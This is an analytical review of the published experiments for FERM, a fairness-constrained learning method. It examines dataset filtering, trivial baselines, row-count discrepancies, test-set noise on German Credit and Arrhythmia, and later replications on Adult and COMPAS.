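Most of the reduction in DEO comes from the fairness constraint rather than from tuning. On Adult, tuning the SVM by the 90% rule reduced the DEO from 0.18 to 0.14, and adding the constraint reduced it to 0.01. The other datasets show the same pattern. On Drug, for example, the DEO fell from 0.45 to 0.38 with tuning and to 0.07 with FERM.

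The post-processing results look wrong. Adult has about 1,200 high-earning women for training and 470 for testing, so thresholds that equalise the groups' TPRs in training should usually leave a test gap of around 0.03 or less, yet the table gives 0.10 and 0.11. On COMPAS, linear post-processing even raised the DEO, from 0.17 to 0.21. A linear model with a dozen features hardly overfits on Adult, so setting the thresholds on overfitted training scores would not explain all of these results. FERM's lead over post-processing in this table is therefore weak evidence that FERM is the better method. *CONFAIR* (2021) nevertheless copies its results for the method of Hardt and colleagues from Donini and colleagues instead of running the method again.

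### The filter on datasets

Donini and colleagues kept a dataset only if the SVM tuned by the 90% rule had a DEO above 0.1, so they discarded several common datasets, including Diabetes, Heart and SAT. Testing a fairness method requires data with some unfairness to reduce, but the filter affects the averages in three ways.

- The average improvement applies to datasets with a large gap. Across all the datasets the researchers considered, it would be smaller.
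- The filter removes the datasets on which tuning was enough to bring the gap below 0.1. The table therefore understates how often a user could do without the constraint.
- On small datasets, the filter favours baselines that had bad luck. Suppose an SVM's true gap is 0.05 and the measured gap has a standard error of 0.10. The dataset passes the filter 38% of the time, and when it does, the measured DEO averages 0.16. The same SVM would average only 0.09 on new people.

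A constraint with no effect would thus have appeared to cut the gap from 0.16 to 0.09 if the researchers had tested FERM on new people. They tested all methods on the same datasets, so the methods share some of the chance error and the distortion is smaller. The distortion matters most for German Credit, whose baseline DEO of 0.10 barely meets the threshold. It matters less for Adult, where the standard error is only about 0.025.

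### Trivial baselines

The published table has no row for a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, which always has a DEO of zero. Such a classifier can reach an accuracy of 0.70 on German Credit and 0.76 on Adult, or 0.75 on Adult without the rows that have missing values.

The next table adds these baselines to the RBF results with the sensitive attribute included. The third and fifth columns are not from the paper. The last column gives the accuracy of a random mixture of the accuracy-tuned SVM and the constant answer, with enough constant answers to lower the DEO to FERM's.

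| Dataset | SVM tuned for accuracy: accuracy (DEO) | Same answer for everyone: accuracy | FERM: accuracy (DEO) | Mixture with FERM's DEO: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.79 (0.14) | 0.54 | 0.79 (0.03) | 0.59 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 (0.18) | 0.54 | 0.73 (0.05) | 0.60 |
| Adult | 0.84 (0.18) | 0.75 | 0.81 (0.01) | 0.76 |
| German Credit | 0.74 (0.12) | 0.70 | 0.73 (0.05) | 0.72 |

FERM beats the mixture by about five points on Adult and by much more on COMPAS and Arrhythmia. On German Credit its advantage is about one point, but its accuracy varied by four points between repetitions.

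Linear FERM does worse by this standard. On German Credit its accuracy is 0.69 with or without the sensitive attribute, so approving everyone is slightly more accurate and perfectly fair. On Adult without sex among the features, linear FERM has an accuracy of 0.75 and a DEO of 0.01, no better than rejecting everyone. With sex included, its accuracy is 0.77, between one and two points above the mixture's. The methods of Hardt and Zafar do worse still on German Credit. Three of their four accuracies with a linear model or the attribute included are close to 0.70 or far below it, so beating them there means little.

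#### Drug

The Drug results do not fit the description of the label. In the public data, 1,605 of the 1,885 respondents had never used heroin, so predicting "never used" for everyone would be 85% accurate. No method in the table exceeds 82%, not even the SVMs tuned only for accuracy. An SVM with the smallest value of C would predict "never used" for everyone, so tuning for accuracy should have given at least 85%.

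The Drug results in the FERM paper may be for a drug other than heroin. The paper lists heroin as problem number 16, but heroin is the eleventh drug in the data file and the sixteenth is magic mushrooms. We can't compare the Drug accuracies with a trivial baseline until we know which drug was used as the label.

#### The tuning rule on German Credit

The 90% rule is loose enough to admit trivial classifiers. The best SVM on German Credit has an accuracy of about 0.74, so any classifier with an accuracy above 0.67 passes, including one that approves everyone, which has an accuracy of 0.70.

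One of the 120 settings is certain to approve everyone if the SVM has an intercept, as it does in the researchers' released code. At C = 0.0001, each training example can add or subtract at most 0.0001 from an applicant's score. The total weight on good credits must equal the total weight on bad ones, of which there are at most 300, so all the examples together can move a score by at most

2 × 300 × 0.0001 = 0.06

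At this setting, most good credits must have a score of at least 1, so the intercept is at least 0.94 and every score is positive. This classifier passes the 90% threshold with a DEO of zero, so the rule should have selected it or another classifier with a DEO of zero.

The published SVM instead has an accuracy of 0.74 and a DEO of 0.10. Donini and colleagues may have excluded constant classifiers, searched a different grid for this dataset or left out the intercept. Excluding constant classifiers would be sensible, but anyone reproducing the results needs to know about it.

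### The row counts

Three row counts in the supplement's table need correction or explanation.

German Credit has 1,000 rows, as the UCI Machine Learning Repository confirms, so the figure of 1,700 is probably a misprint. If the researchers had used duplicated rows, the same borrower could have appeared in both the training and test sets and raised the accuracy. Their accuracy of 0.74 matches that of the unconstrained model in the experiments of Lohaus and colleagues.

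The figure of 12,661 test rows for Adult is not a misprint, even though the official test set has 16,281 rows, or 15,060 without missing values. The sample output released with the code, *fair ERM*, includes a test accuracy of 0.8083879630, which is exactly 10,235/12,661, and a training accuracy of exactly 26,385/32,561. The training and test sizes add up to 45,222, the number of rows in the whole dataset without missing values.

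The code therefore seems to delete incomplete rows first and then use the first 32,561 remaining rows for training. The official training file has 32,561 rows before deletion, but only 30,162 of them are complete, so about 2,400 people from the official test set end up in the training data. Nobody is in both of the resulting sets, so the test is still valid. However, this is not the provided split that the paper says it uses, so its results are not strictly comparable with those of papers that do use it.

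For COMPAS, the supplement describes the file on violent reoffending, but the row count of 6,172 matches the general file after ProPublica's filtering. The violent-reoffending file has only 4,743 rows before filtering. *Coping with Mistreatment in Fair Algorithms* (2021) reruns the FERM code on the violent subset, so its COMPAS results concern a different label from the published FERM results. It also evaluates FERM by the gap in false positive rates, which FERM's constraint on positive examples does not limit.

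The features may also differ between papers. Donini and colleagues report accuracies of 0.72 to 0.76 for their unconstrained models on COMPAS, while Lohaus and colleagues obtain about 0.67.

### How many foreign workers

German Credit has only 37 foreign workers, 33 of whom repaid, and 667 other borrowers who repaid.

The FERM paper does not state its test set sizes. *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2019) used 30% of German Credit for testing, and two of its authors also worked on FERM. The table applies the usual standard-error formula to several test set sizes, assuming a TPR of 0.90 in both groups.

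| Share of the data used for testing | Foreign workers who repaid | Standard error of the gap | Average DEO if there is no true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 3 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 20% | about 7 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 30% | about 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 100%, by adding up ten folds | 33 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With a 30% test set, each foreign worker who repaid accounts for 0.10 of the group's TPR. FERM's improvement over the accuracy-tuned SVM, from 0.12 to 0.05, therefore amounts to less than one person per test set, or just over two people in the whole file.

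Repeating the experiment ten times does not help much, because every repetition draws on the same 33 people. The SVM's DEO of 0.12 is close to what a perfectly fair classifier would average on test sets of 10% or 20% of the data. German Credit therefore provides no reliable evidence on whether FERM reduces the gap.

*FairALM* (2020) compares another constrained training method with FERM. It also uses foreign-worker status on German Credit, so its DEO figures on that dataset have the same weakness.

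### The Lasso experiment

Linear FERM works by changing the features, so it can be applied before any linear method. Donini and colleagues demonstrated this on the Arrhythmia dataset, where sex was among the 279 features. They used the Lasso, which suits data with many features and few examples, and then repeated the experiment with half the training data.

| Method | Full training set: accuracy | DEO | Half the training set: accuracy | DEO |
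|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, tuned for accuracy | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.03 | 0.16 ± 0.03 |
| Lasso, tuned for accuracy | 0.79 ± 0.07 | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| Lasso, tuned by the 90% rule | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.05 |
| Lasso, post-processed | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.06 | 0.08 ± 0.07 |
| Lasso with FERM | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.04 |

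Lasso with FERM also stayed sparse. With the full training set, it used 7.5 features on average, compared with 22.7 for the Lasso tuned for accuracy. With half the training set, the averages were 9.0 and 14.1.

Donini and colleagues conclude that less training data makes the other models less fair, while FERM keeps the gap small. The loss of accuracy is clear, but the DEO of the other methods rose by only 0.02 to 0.04, which is within the variation between repetitions. Tuning can also affect fairness considerably on a small dataset, since the 90% rule alone reduced the Lasso's DEO from 0.11 to 0.07 in this experiment.

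FERM's DEO of 0.03 is surprisingly low for a dataset of 452 patients. If half of them have a positive label and the sexes are equally common, a 30% test set contains about 34 positives of each sex. At a TPR of 0.80, even a perfectly fair classifier would have an average DEO of about 0.08. If each repetition pooled the results of ten folds, that average would be about 0.04, much closer to the published figure. Readers therefore need to know how the researchers formed the test sets to judge whether 0.03 is a good result or due to luck.

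### Adult in later tests

The drop in DEO from 0.18 to 0.01 on Adult is too large to be noise. With about 470 high-earning women in the test set, the difference is nearly five standard errors, even if the two models' errors are treated as independent. The value of 0.01 is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.06. Donini and colleagues report only the DEO, not each group's TPR, so the gap may have closed because the model found more high-earning women or because it missed more high-earning men.

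Other experiments on Adult found smaller effects, particularly with an RBF kernel.

| Experiment | Kernel | Unconstrained: accuracy (DEO) | FERM: accuracy (DEO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donini and colleagues | RBF | 0.84 (0.18) | 0.81 (0.01) |
| *fair ERM*, small training set | RBF | 0.83 (0.22) | 0.83 (0.12) |
| Lohaus and colleagues | RBF | 0.82 (0.24) | 0.81 (0.17) |
| *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* | RBF | 0.84 (0.07) | 0.83 (0.09) |
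| *fair ERM* | Linear | 0.81 (0.11) | 0.80 (0.03) |
| *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* | Linear | 0.81 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.01) |

With a linear kernel, the gap fell to 0.03 or less in both later rows and accuracy hardly changed. The linear run of *fair ERM* was about three points more accurate than a random mixture with the same DEO, so linear FERM can do better on Adult than it does in the published table.

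With an RBF kernel, the result depends heavily on the set-up. In the *fair ERM* example, the DEO was 0.08 even on the training data, despite a tolerance of zero, so the relaxation left part of the gap. Accuracy fell from 87% on the training data to 83% on the test data, a sign of overfitting. Lohaus and colleagues left sex out of the features and tuned for accuracy alone, and most of the gap remained. In their tests, FERM's constraint matched SearchFair on most datasets only under the 90% rule. The published 0.01 is therefore best attributed to the constraint and the tuning rule together.

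*Optimized Score Transformation for Consistent Fair Classification* (2019) could not test RBF FERM on Adult or COMPAS because training took too much computation. It found that post-processing the probabilities from a linear SVM substantially outperformed linear FERM. The comparison used equalised odds, which puts FERM at a disadvantage because FERM constrains only the true positive rate. The result still adds to the doubts about the weak post-processing baseline in the original table.

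Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) report a more favourable result in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*. They gave each method 100 attempts at tuning and kept the most accurate model with a demographic parity gap of at most 0.1. FERM had an error of 0.164 on Adult and 0.285 on COMPAS, compared with 0.175 and 0.307 for an ordinary linear model tuned to meet the same limit. The constraint thus added one to two percentage points of accuracy over tuning alone. All these errors are somewhat too low because they were measured on the validation data used to select the models.

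The preprocessing version of FERM did worse in the same comparison. Its error on Adult was 0.228 ± 0.013, while labelling everyone negative gives about 0.237.

*Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (2021) tested an ordinary SVM for equal opportunity on three of the other datasets. At the 5% level, the test rejected equal opportunity in 100% of trials on COMPAS, 68.4% on Arrhythmia and 30.1% on Drug. Drug has the largest DEO in the published table but only 165 non-white respondents, so even a large gap is often hard to distinguish from chance. COMPAS is the best of these three datasets for testing whether FERM closes a real gap.
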